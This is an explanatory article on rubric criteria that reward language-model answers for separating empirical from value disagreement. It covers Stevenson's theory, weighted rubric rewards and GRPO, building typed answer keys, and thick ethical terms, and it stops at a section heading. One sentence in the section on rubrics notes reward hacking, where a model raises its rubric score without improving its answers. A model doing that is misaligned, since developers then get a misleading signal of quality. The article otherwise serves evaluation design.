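# Scoring whether an answer correctly separates empirical disagreement from value disagreement

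## What the criterion rewards and the terms it uses

People who disagree about a contested question often disagree about both what is true (an empirical disagreement) and what matters (a value disagreement). A language model's answer about such a dispute can separate the two or conflate them. Developers commonly train and evaluate models against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer, and one criterion can be whether the answer separates the two kinds of disagreement correctly. The distinction comes from twentieth-century moral philosophy, especially the work of the American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson. Recent work on reinforcement learning supplied the scoring method. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each answer it produces and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that received higher rewards.

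A town council is considering cutting the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 km/h. Ana supports the cut because she expects fewer people to get hurt. Ben opposes it. He expects most drivers to ignore the new signs, and he thinks avoiding a handful of injuries doesn't justify the time lost by everyone who obeys them. Someone asks a model what Ana and Ben disagree about.

A separating answer might read: "The disagreement is partly about a fact. Whether injuries would fall, and by how much, depends on how many drivers comply, and towns that have already made the change can provide evidence on that. But the disagreement is also about how much delay an avoided injury is worth, and that could continue even if everyone accepted the same injury figures."

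An answer that blurs empirical and value disagreement might read: "This is a debate between safety and freedom. Supporters put protecting pedestrians first, while opponents care more about convenience and personal responsibility. In the end it comes down to your values."

The blurring answer is courteous and gives each camp a sentence, but it misrepresents Ben. Half of his case is a prediction about drivers, which the answer presents as a taste for convenience. Anyone who relied on this answer would have no reason to look up compliance figures, which might be enough to change Ben's mind. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and promise that traffic studies will show who is right. That answer leaves out the trade-off between delay and injury, which the council would still have to make whatever the studies found.

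### Stevenson's two kinds of disagreement

Stevenson called empirical disagreement "disagreement in belief" and value disagreement "disagreement in attitude". People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when one favours what the other opposes, so that they cannot both get what they want. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Self Quiz*, a student quiz on his essay "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", gives an example in which one person is confident that Candidate O will become the next president and another suspects that it will be Candidate M. They disagree in belief because they differ over what will happen, though they may well want the same candidate to win.

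According to *Reasons and Persuasion*, a chapter of the book *Ethical Emotivism*, Stevenson distinguished empirical from value disagreements by the kind of psychological state in dispute. Grammar is therefore a poor guide. "Nobody will slow down" and "it isn't worth it" are both assertions, but only the first puts a belief about drivers in dispute.

Stevenson thought that ethical arguments usually involve both disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary* of the essay, and that each affects the other. Scientific methods can normally settle a disagreement in belief, and settling it can help to resolve the disagreement in attitude. If Ben learned that drivers do slow down, he might drop his opposition. Attitudes also determine which disputed beliefs are relevant. The injury figures matter to this argument because Ana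 and Ben both care whether people get hurt. Stevenson held that attitudes predominate, partly for this reason and partly because an ethical dispute ends only when the conflict of attitudes ends, which may not happen even if both sides agree on all the facts.

A correct answer has to say which parts of the dispute are empirical and which are about values, rather than classify the whole dispute as one or the other. An answer makes a mistake if it treats the value part as something no fact could bear on.

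The analysis also applies to one person's uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* distinguishes interpersonal moral problems, where people disagree, from personal ones, where an individual is uncertain. Someone who asks a model whether to support the new limit may be unsure what it would achieve, or unsure how much delay to accept for it, and needs different help in each case.

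Stevenson's wider theory of ethics is controversial. He was an expressivist, meaning he took moral judgments to express attitudes. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, point out that expressivists have trouble accounting for disagreement. If ethical judgments are more like desires than beliefs, it is puzzling why a clash between them should count as a disagreement and not just a difference. A rubric writer does not have to solve this puzzle, because the criterion relies only on the observation that people may agree on all the non-moral facts and still reach different verdicts. Philosophers who believe in moral truths can accept that too.

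### The terms

An *empirical disagreement* is a disagreement about what is, was or will be the case, including causes and forecasts, which evidence could in principle settle. How many people will get hurt on these streets in five years' time is an empirical question, even though nobody can answer it today. So is the question of what the new limit changed, even though nobody will ever observe that directly, since there is no second copy of the town with the old limit still in force. An answer that treats a question as one of values because it is hard has made an error. Claims about what people want are empirical too. A survey can establish whether most residents prefer the lower limit, but whether the council ought to give them what they prefer is a different question.

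A *value disagreement* is a disagreement about what is good, right or more important that could persist even if the parties agreed on all the facts. We can test whether Ana and Ben have one by supposing that they accept the same figures for injuries and minutes lost, and asking whether they would still disagree.

In a *definitional disagreement*, the parties differ over what a word covers. Suppose Ana calls Mill Road a residential street and Ben calls it a through road, though they agree on how many people live there and how many cars pass. If they would set the same limit on it anyway, the disagreement is merely verbal. If Ben withholds the word "residential" because he wants traffic on Mill Road to keep moving, the definitional disagreement hides a value disagreement. Words such as "safe", which both describe and evaluate (philosophers call them *thick terms*), make these two cases harder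 to tell apart.

Most disputes include disagreements that nobody needs to resolve. A *crux* is a point on which the parties differ and whose resolution would change the conclusion of at least one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ben would accept the lower limit if it prevented at least ten injuries a year but expects it to prevent two, while Ana expects fifteen and would support it even for two. The size of the effect is then a crux because proof that Ana is right about it would change Ben's conclusion, even though proof that Ben is right would not change Ana's. The number of injuries that would justify the delay is also a crux, but one about values, because if Ana persuaded Ben that two were enough, he would change sides without changing his forecast. The two might also disagree about whether the signs will cost 40,000 or 60,000 euros. That disagreement is empirical, but it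 is not a crux if neither of them would change position over 20,000 euros. An answer can label it correctly and still misdirect the reader by putting it first.

### From a rubric to a reward

Each item on a rubric is a *criterion*, which a *grader* judges separately. The grader may be a person, but in training it is usually another language model because training requires many judgments. For a criterion like this one, the grader also needs an *answer key*, a reference that describes the dispute's empirical, value and definitional parts and its cruxes.

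Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give a standard form of the calculation. A rubric has K criteria, and criterion k carries a weight w_k. The grader returns s_k = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and s_k = 0 if it does not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = sum(w_k s_k) / sum(w_k)

The table applies this to the two answers about the speed limit. The criteria, weights and scores are invented for illustration.

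| Criterion | Weight | Separating answer | Blurring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no false statement about speed limits, drivers or injuries | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the two sides equal space and equal courtesy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctly separates the empirical from the value disagreement | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward R | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

Without the last row both answers would earn 5/5, and training would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

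The model learns from comparisons between answers. Yang and colleagues used a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several answers to the same prompt, sixteen in their experiments, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. To continue the illustration, suppose a model produces four answers, one separating and three blurring, with rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.217, so the separating answer receives about +1.73 and each blurring answer about −0.58. Training then makes the separating answer more likely and the others less likely. A criterion that all the answers meet, or that none of them meets, contributes nothing because it adds the same amount to every reward.

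Their rubrics covered medicine and science, not political or moral disputes, so their work shows how the reward operates but not how well this criterion works. It also shows that a rubric score is only a proxy for quality, and that a model can learn to raise the score without improving its answers (reward hacking).

### Why score the account of the dispute

Reinforcement learning is most straightforward when answers can be checked against a correct one, as in mathematics. Yang and colleagues explain that rubrics are used for open-ended tasks, which have no such answer. Contested questions add another difficulty, because rewarding "yes, lower the limit" would train the model to take a side, while rewarding any answer that avoids a verdict would train it to say very little.

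An answer's account of the dispute is a better target for scoring, since it can be right or wrong even when the verdict is open. Ben's objection rests partly on a forecast about compliance, so an answer that attributes it entirely to his values is mistaken, and Ana can see the mistake as well as Ben can. Separating the empirical disagreement from the value disagreement also helps the person asking, who learns which parts of the question to look up and which to decide.

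In a comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader proposes something similar. The commenter considers presenting "both sides" well-intentioned but crude, and wants models to explicitly identify empirical claims and value judgments and keep them separate, especially where values conflict. This is one person's proposal, which the commenter argues for but does not test.

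### What developers ask of answers to contested questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for their models' behaviour that cover questions on which people lack consensus. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) treats factual and moral questions differently. On factual questions, the model should rely on evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally present laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery and genocide. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to how widely each is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. It should also avoid false neutrality where there is no moral ambiguity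 or valid opposing view.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later revisions, in December 2025 and on August 18, 2026. The August revision clarified, among other things, how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes list no change to the guidance on moral and factual questions, although they mention some small, unspecified edits. OpenAI describes the Spec there as an outline of *intended* behaviour, so none of this is evidence of how its models behave.

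The Spec sorts whole questions, but most contested questions have both empirical and value parts. People who argue about euthanasia disagree about the value of autonomy and about whether legal safeguards protect patients whose relatives pressure them. The instruction to weigh views by their evidential support has the same problem. It makes good sense for the claim that a wealth tax drives capital abroad, but much less for the claim that the rich owe more to their fellow citizens. A model has to separate the two kinds of claim before it can follow the instruction sensibly.

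Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) lists six ideal behaviours for political topics, including maintaining factual accuracy and comprehensiveness, and trying to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". The second of these treats empirical and moral disagreement the same way, so a model could comply by setting out several perspectives without ever indicating whether people disagree about evidence or values. The accompanying evaluation, which compares a model's responses to paired prompts from opposing political standpoints, does not score whether the model makes that distinction.

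Anthropic also has a constitution for its Claude models, a longer statement of values and principles. When it was released in January 2026, Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it directly in training, including to rank responses. It lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics among Claude's default behaviours. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn this default off, for instance on a service that supplies one-sided material for debate practice. A rubric writer should likewise apply the criterion to requests for an account of a dispute, not to requests for a speech on one side of it.

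### Why balance and accuracy are not enough

OpenAI's own sample answers suggest that criteria for balance and factual accuracy do not already cover this separation. On whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, the answer that OpenAI marks as compliant is balanced, setting revenue for public services and fairness against lower investment and capital flight. But it lists fairness next to revenue as one more benefit, without indicating that economists can study how much revenue a tax raises but cannot settle in the same way whether the tax is fair. The closing sentence refers to economic impact and to "societal values regarding fairness and efficiency", which a lenient grader might accept as a separation. A strict grader would object that the answer does not identify which of the disputed claims concern economic impact and which concern values.

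Accuracy does not guarantee separation either. An answer about the speed limit could report every injury study correctly and then conclude that the evidence shows the council should lower the limit. That conclusion depends on an unstated value judgment, that the injuries avoided outweigh the minutes lost. A fact-checker would miss this because every figure in the answer would be correct.

A model can also state correctly that Ana and Ben disagree over compliance and over how bad delay would be, but then misquote the compliance figures or give Ana four paragraphs and Ben one line. That answer should earn the points for separation and lose those for accuracy or balance. If a rubric combines all three into a single item such as "handles the controversy well", the developer can't tell which one the model got wrong.

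## Breaking a dispute into typed claims to make an answer key

Writing out each side's argument claim by claim and labeling each claim separately is a safer way to make an answer key than relying on a general impression. A key writer who relies on an impression may simply copy the dispute's slogan, such as "safety against freedom". The procedure below adapts a method that Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) developed in *Why They Disagree* for interviews about the risks of AI.

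### Listing and typing the claims

The first step is to write each side's conclusion as a sentence and check that the two conflict. Ana concludes that the council should lower the speed limit, and Ben concludes that it shouldn't. These conflict because nobody could hold both views at once. If Ben had only said that the council should mend the bridge first, there might be no dispute, since Ana could agree with him and still want the lower limit.

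The key writer next lists the premises each person needs to reach their conclusion, including unstated ones. Ana's forecast of fewer injuries would support a limit of 5 km/h just as well, so her argument also needs the premise that the injuries avoided are worth the delay. The key writer adds this premise and marks it as unstated, because it is a reconstruction that Ana might reject.

Then label each premise as empirical, value or definitional, and note whether an empirical premise is a forecast or a claim about causes.

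| Premise | Type | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Most drivers will obey the new limit | Empirical (forecast) | No |
| A2. Slower cars injure fewer people | Empirical (cause) | No |
| A3. Fewer people will get hurt on these streets | Empirical (forecast) | Yes |
| A4. The injuries avoided are worth the delay | Value | No |
| B1. Most drivers will ignore the new signs | Empirical (forecast) | Yes |
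| B2. The cut will prevent only a handful of injuries | Empirical (forecast) | Yes |
| B3. Avoiding a handful of injuries isn't worth the delay | Value | Yes |

The key writer next looks for claims on the two lists that can't both be right. A1 and B1 contradict each other. A4 and B3 only seem to, because someone could consistently think that avoiding fifteen injuries a year is worth the delay and that avoiding two is not. To find out whether Ana and Ben disagree about values, the key writer has to ask them both about the same number of injuries. In the invented figures for this dispute, Ben would accept the delay only if it avoided at least ten injuries a year, and Ana would accept it for two, so they would disagree about whether avoiding five is worth it.

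The last step is to separate the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the parties settled a root. Ana and Ben expect different numbers of injuries mainly because they expect different numbers of drivers to comply. Both accept that slower cars hurt fewer people, so if they agreed about compliance, they would probably agree about injuries too. The disagreement about compliance is therefore a root, and the one about injuries derives from it. They would still disagree about how much delay an avoided injury is worth even if they agreed about compliance, so that disagreement is also a root.

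### Would they still disagree if they agreed on the facts?

Key writers can test for a value disagreement by supposing that the parties agree on the facts. They should run this test at least twice, once with each side's facts, because the results can differ. For example, Ana and Ben would both support the lower limit if they both accepted Ana's forecast, but they would still disagree if they both accepted Ben's.

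Their different values therefore lead them to different conclusions only if Ben is right about the drivers. A key that just lists "how much delay is acceptable" under values would omit this condition. A better entry would specify that the parties would agree if the cut prevented ten or more injuries a year, but would disagree because of their values if it prevented fewer.

### Would they still disagree without the word?

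For definitional disagreements, key writers can ban the disputed word and check whether any disagreement remains. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the method of elimination in *Verbal Disputes*. The parties to a dispute over a sentence S stop using its suspect term T. They then look for another sentence, S′, that is part of the original dispute and that they disagree about for reasons other than language. If they find one, the original dispute was not wholly verbal; otherwise, it probably was.

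Chalmers applies the method to whether Pluto is a planet. Without the word "planet", two people may find that they agree about Pluto's size, its orbit and everything else relevant. They might still disagree about whether scientists should choose astronomical terms for their usefulness, but he doesn't count that disagreement, because settling it would settle the Pluto question only by settling what "planet" means.

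His test for whether S′ is part of the original dispute is close to the test for a crux. Reasonable parties who agreed that S′ was true would also agree that S was true, and if they agreed that S′ was false, they would agree that S was false. In the Mill Road example, banning the word "residential" would reveal Ben's wish to keep traffic moving.

One exception to the method is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral term were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. English has many moral words, but a key writer who bans "wrong", then "ought", then "should" will eventually leave the parties unable to state their dispute, without having shown that it was verbal.

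Another exception is that a dispute about a word can be important in its own right. Whether an act counts as "torture" may affect how a community regards it, and the legal definition of "marriage" affects people's lives. A key should mark such a disagreement as definitional without dismissing it as trivial.

Chalmers also stresses that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on what the parties already agree about, so one pair of people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence that another pair disputes substantively. He offers the method as a heuristic, not a mechanical procedure. But the philosopher Daniel Cohnitz notes that some of his colleagues reject the assumption that people can detect or resolve merely verbal disputes by drawing terminological distinctions.

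### Typing disagreements at scale

Working through one dispute by hand takes time, and a rubric may need keys for hundreds. Koçak and colleagues automated most of this work with language models. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form series, from April 2018 to March 2026. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted the guests' conclusions, 1,943 in total, and the premises behind them.

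The researchers used five types of premise: factual (what is or was the case), forecast, causal, definitional and evaluative. Factual, forecast and causal premises are empirical, and evaluative premises are value claims. At each step, two "worker" models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, did the task independently, and an "integrator", OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their outputs with the source material and made the final decision.

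Speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76.0% of the conclusions. The models judged 42.5% of evaluative premises and 39.7% of definitional ones to be unstated, but only 9.1% of factual premises and 4.9% of forecasts. An answer key built only from what people say would therefore make a dispute look more empirical than it is.

The researchers then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity), employment, and human relationships, including AI companions. The two speakers in a pair did not need to have met. For each pair, the models first judged whether one speaker could hold both conclusions. They found a real conflict in 82.0% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 36.9% of the 2,358 on employment, and 25.7% of the 1,030 on relationships.

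Where the conclusions conflicted, the models looked for the incompatible premises and gave each conflict a type. To identify the root conflicts, they checked whether each conflict would dissolve if the speakers reconciled another one. When they compared the computer scientists Yann LeCun (optimistic) and Roman Yampolskiy (pessimistic), they found seven conflicts, three of them roots. The other four all depended on whether superintelligence will arrive gradually. One of these was over whether engineers can make AI safe by adding guardrails step by step.

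Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the disagreements with its share of the premises in the two arguments, because people who talk mostly about causes will tend to disagree mostly about causes. If 30% of the premises are causal, 30% of the disagreements should be causal too, unless causes are especially contentious. The table gives each type's share of root disagreements, with its share of premises in brackets as the baseline.

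| Type | Existential risk | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%), of all disagreements, not only roots |

On existential risk, causes and forecasts made up about two thirds of the roots of disagreement, and values came up less often than the baseline predicts. An answer that said these speakers simply care about different things would be wrong about most of them. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

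The result for relationships is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives values and definitions a "distinctively larger role" in that debate. Evaluative disagreements exceeded their baseline by 7.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.8 to +20.6, so the true excess could be zero. Definitional disagreements exceeded theirs by 3.7 points, with an interval from −1.6 to +11.3 that also includes zero. The sample was small, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Causal disagreements were still the largest group.

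Speakers may also leave unstated the values they take for granted, which could hide a value conflict from anyone working from transcripts. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models reconstruct unstated premises. They also point to a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months and traced the experts' disagreements to causal models and forecasts more than to morals. The second defence is stronger, because a reconstructed premise is only a model's guess at what the speaker assumed. Neither defence shows that the wider public disagrees in the same way as the guests on one podcast.

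### A mixed dispute about jobs

The average for a topic doesn't reliably predict the mix of disagreements in a particular dispute. Only 6.7% of the root disagreements about employment were evaluative, but the models labeled half of the roots as evaluative when they compared Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Altman expects a richer society and is not concerned, while Dalio wants governments to treat the job losses as an emergency.

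The models found four roots:

- Will the gains from AI spread widely or concentrate? (causal)
- Will displacement correct itself without deliberate policy? (causal)
- Is the transition desirable on balance, or a serious harm to social stability? (evaluative)
- Does it warrant urgent policy action even if it is beneficial on average? (evaluative)

An answer that called this dispute purely economic or purely moral would miss half of it. But the last question may not be a root disagreement. If Altman convinced Dalio that displaced workers would find good jobs without help, Dalio might stop calling for urgent action, and their disagreement over it would disappear along with the causal one. Someone writing the answer key can get closer to the value disagreement by asking what society owes to workers who stay worse off while most people gain, a question that would remain open even if the two men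 agreed on every forecast.

The two interviews are also more than 300 episodes apart. Anyone who builds a key from old interviews should check that the speakers still hold the same views, particularly their forecasts.

### How far to trust the types

Human reviewers checked only part of this work. Two doctoral students extracted arguments from thirty of the summaries and reviewed the models' extractions from the same thirty. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, and neither found anything fabricated. The students worked from summaries that models had written, so they could not have caught a summary that misrepresented the interview. They also did not check how the models typed the disagreements between speakers, which matters most for an answer key.

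The support for those types is a reliability table at the end of the paper, which shows how often the models agreed with each other.

| Measure | Existential risk | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers found the same conflict | 74.2% | 69.3% | 70.9% |
| They gave a matched conflict the same type | 84.6% | 82.9% | 87.2% |
| Both matched the final decision on root or derivative | 72.5% | 80.0% | 86.5% |

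These rates are encouraging but don't establish accuracy, since two models can make the same mistake. They also compound, so if the rate for types applies to every conflict in the first row, both workers found and identically typed about 63% of the conflicts on existential risk (0.742 × 0.846). The table also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Labeling a forecast as a causal claim doesn't harm the key, because both are empirical, but labeling a causal claim as evaluative puts an empirical claim on the value side. Someone who uses models to draft answer keys should therefore have a person check at least whether each claim is correctly labeled as empirical or evaluative.

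People who accept the same studies can still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough to act on, and this kind of disagreement is hard to classify as empirical or evaluative. When Koçak and colleagues resolved a few irregular labels by hand, they counted disagreements about whether evidence gives valid grounds for belief or action as evaluative, and they acknowledge that their five types don't mark such disagreements separately. An answer key can be more precise by separating two questions. Whether a study's design supports its causal claim is an empirical question, which statisticians can help answer. How much certainty a city should demand before it acts is partly a question of values, because it depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

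### Why the categories matter

An automated tool can describe disagreement clearly but use categories that are no use for this criterion. *TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes an argument and generates responses from up to three worldviews at a time, out of six that include libertarian, religious-conservative and communist ones. The system then sorts the differences into value conflicts, definition differences, assumption gaps and priority differences.

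| Type in the answer key | Koçak and colleagues | TruthSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Factual, forecast, causal | Some assumption gaps |
| Value | Evaluative | Value conflicts, priority differences, other assumption gaps |
| Definitional | Definitional | Definition differences |

Stieger and colleagues define assumption gaps as covering "different empirical or normative assumptions", so the category combines the two things that an answer key has to keep apart. The system also treats an argument's premises as facts that all the worldviews share, and varies the worldviews' values and definitions. Given Ana's argument, it would treat the fall in injuries as a shared fact, although that is what Ben disputes.

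Stieger and colleagues asked 52 participants how well they understood the analysis of disagreements, and the average rating was 4.07 out of 5. The study did not evaluate whether the analysis was correct, leaving that to future work. A reader can understand a wrong diagnosis, so the ratings don't justify using the system's output as an answer key.

### Carrying the separation through to a decision

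*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman used this kind of separation in the 1970s to help settle a real dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, arguing that the old bullets often failed to stop a person from shooting back and that hollow points would also be less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries and amounted to outlawed "dum-dum" bullets. Denver Public Library holds proposed legislation to ban them, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974).

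Both sides argued for or against particular bullets and called on ballistics experts for support. Hammond and Adelman thought this confused what a bullet should accomplish with how particular bullets behave. Policy makers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, and the experts were in effect making policy.

The psychologists first learned from the policy makers that three features of a bullet mattered: how well it stopped an attacker, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each feature, without having to say which bullet the police should use. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings, giving the three features equal weight, and identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The police and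 the city council accepted it.

The calculation is a weighted sum. If a bullet has ratings r₁, r₂ and r₃, and the features have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, its score is

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

The ratings are empirical judgments and the weights are value judgments. The bullets and numbers below are invented for illustration, and higher ratings are always better.

| Bullet | Stops attacker | Avoids serious injury | Spares bystanders | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
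|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 50 | 50 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| Hollow-point X | 90 | 20 | 25 | 45.0 | 76.5 |
| Hollow-point Y | 75 | 60 | 60 | 65.0 | 72.0 |

Bullet Y is better than the standard bullet on every feature, so no choice of weights could favour the standard one. The choice between X and Y depends on the weights. If the two kinds of harm share the remaining weight equally, X overtakes Y once stopping power gets more than about 71% of the total. Two council members who gave stopping power 30% and 60% would disagree about values but still choose the same bullet, so their disagreement would not be a crux.

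Something similar may explain why Denver could agree. The recommended bullet was better in all three respects than the one already in use, so both sides could prefer it without agreeing on how much each respect mattered. Most disputes offer no such option. Equal weighting was not neutral either. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders almost coincided, so giving each a third of the weight meant harm counted for about two thirds of the score.

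Adelman later concluded that policy makers should be responsible for the value judgments and technical experts for the factual ones. Experts can likewise fill in the empirical entries of an answer key, but nobody fills in the "right" weights for the considerations. The key only records that people weigh them differently.

### A key for supervised drug consumption sites

The dispute is whether a city should open a supervised drug consumption site, where people use drugs they obtained elsewhere while trained staff watch for and respond to overdoses. The two conclusions are that the city should open one and that it should not.

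A typical supporter argues that people die because they overdose alone, that staff could save them, and that the city should therefore open a site. This argument depends on two more premises: that people who now use drugs alone would come, and that saving them justifies the cost and the city's involvement in illegal drug use. A typical opponent argues that a site would bring dealing and disorder to its neighbourhood and keep people on drugs. Another opponent may think that a public authority shouldn't provide a place for illegal drug use. The key has to cover both opponents, because evidence that might change the first one's mind might not change the second's.

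| Entry | Question in dispute | Type | What could settle it, or what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Will people who now use drugs alone come to the site? | Empirical (forecast) | Surveys of likely users; attendance at existing sites |
| E2 | Will overdose deaths in the city fall, and by how much? | Empirical (cause); partly derives from E1 | Deaths before and after opening, compared with similar areas that have no site |
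| E3 | Will crime, discarded needles and public drug use nearby rise or fall? | Empirical (cause) | Police records and street counts, with comparison areas |
| E4 | Will clients use more or fewer drugs, and will more or fewer of them enter treatment? | Empirical (cause) | Following clients and comparable non-clients over time |
| E5 | Would the same money prevent more deaths if the city spent it on treatment? | Empirical (cause); partly derives from E2 | Comparisons of cost per death prevented |
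| V1 | Should a city provide a place for illegal drug use if that saves lives? | Value | May persist even if everyone agrees that deaths would fall |
| V2 | How much disorder is it fair to ask neighbours to accept for each death prevented? | Value | May persist even if everyone accepts the same figures for E2 and E3 |
| V3 | Does preventing deaths matter more than reducing drug use, where the two conflict? | Value | May persist even if everyone accepts the same figures for E2 and E4 |
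| V4 | How certain should the city be of the benefits before it acts? | Value | Depends on how bad it would be to open a useless site or to reject a useful one |
| D1 | Does a site "work"? | Definitional; can hide V3 | Replace "work" with "prevent deaths" or "reduce drug use" |
| D2 | Does a site "enable" drug use? | Definitional; can hide E4 or V1 | Replace "enable" with "increase" or "condone" |
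| D3 | Is a site "health care"? | Definitional | Merely verbal unless funding, law or public attitudes depend on the label |

The key should also record what the parties agree on. Most people on both sides presumably want fewer overdose deaths, so an answer that describes the dispute as compassion against indifference includes a disagreement that doesn't exist.

D1 shows why the key needs definitional entries. Suppose a supporter says sites work and an opponent says they don't. If they stop using the word "work", they may find that they agree on the evidence, for instance that a site prevents some deaths and leaves the number of people who use drugs unchanged. They would still disagree about which result matters more (V3), and further studies of the site would not settle that. "Enable" is a thick term, meaning that it both describes an effect and condemns it, so it needs more careful treatment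 than a simple substitution.

The entries also depend on each other. If both sides accepted that a site would prevent no deaths, many supporters would give up the proposal, so E2 is a crux for them. A supporter who mainly wanted drug users to have somewhere to go without fear or contempt might still favour it. If both sides accepted that a site would prevent deaths without adding to disorder, the opponent who worried about the neighbourhood might change sides, but the opponent who objects on principle would still oppose it because of V1. A key for a dispute between two particular people can therefore list their cruxes, while a key for a public dispute also has to specify whose crux each one is, which even experts may disagree about.

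Key writers should word the empirical entries precisely, because similar claims can need different evidence. A record showing that nobody has died inside a site would not settle E2, which is about deaths in the whole city. The people staff revived might have survived elsewhere, or too few people might visit the site to affect the city's total.

The table lists the empirical questions without answering them. Before anyone grades with this key, someone who knows the research should add the findings of current systematic reviews, the strength of the evidence and the dates of the reviews to each of the five empirical entries. Where the evidence is weak or the reviews conflict, that person should note this in the entry and still classify it as empirical.

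## Words and claims that mix description with evaluation

Some words are hard to replace in the way an answer key requires. The key for the supervised drug consumption site could replace "works" with "prevents deaths" or "reduces drug use" with little loss of meaning, but "cruel" is harder to replace. Suppose a city stops paying housing benefit to anyone who misses two appointments, and a critic says, "This policy is cruel." The critic is using one word both to describe what the policy does to people and to condemn it. A grader who has to mark the claim as empirical or evaluative needs to know whether the description can be separated from the condemnation, and philosophers disagree about that.

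### Thick terms

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave thick terms their name in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought that the world guides how people apply these terms and that the terms guide action. Whether a policy counts as cruel depends on what it does, and a policy's cruelty is often a reason to oppose it. Thin terms such as "bad" and "wrong" evaluate without describing much. If the critic had only called the policy bad, nobody could tell whether it hurt tenants or just wasted money.

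Many words that matter in policy arguments are neither clearly thick nor clearly thin. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler listed "fair", "rights", "autonomy", "well-being" and "consent" among the hard cases. A rubric writer therefore can't solve the problem by giving the grader a list of thick words.

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some claims mixing description with evaluation follow from plain facts. She thought it would be inconsistent to admit that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect but deny that it is rude. Calling a remark rude condemns it, so if Foot is right, a condemnation can follow from a description, and a grader could treat "that was rude" as a claim that evidence can settle.

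The usual reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, applies the same inference to "lewd", a word that many people reject. If overt sexual displays are lewd by definition, and lewd things are bad in a way, then anyone who admits that a dance was an overt sexual display has to condemn it. But plenty of people admit this and refuse to condemn the dance, without contradicting themselves. The reply may not be decisive because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, refusing to call something lewd might be like refusing to call dried plums prunes, which doesn't stop them from being prunes. Still, the reply gives a grader good reason not to accept "the facts prove that it's cruel" as it stands.

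### The case against separating the parts

John McDowell argues that a word like "cruel" does not divide into a neutral description that picks out the right cases and a separate evaluation. If it did, someone could learn the description alone and predict which new acts a community would call cruel, without any grasp of why its members disapprove. McDowell thinks nobody could do this. An outsider doesn't have to share the disapproval, but does have to try to make sense of it.

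Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that no neutral description can replace "cruel". "Causes deep suffering" doesn't work, because before anaesthesia every surgeon caused deep suffering, and surgeons weren't normally being cruel. Someone who sets out to corrupt a gifted young person, so that the talent comes to nothing, may also be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. To repair the description we would have to add something like "without good reason", which is an evaluation.

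Putnam also noted that people use "cruel" for different purposes. A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising the teacher, while a historian who writes that a regime's cruelties provoked a rebellion is explaining an event. He took this as evidence that "cruel" does not fall on only one side of the supposed boundary between facts and values.

### Three replies

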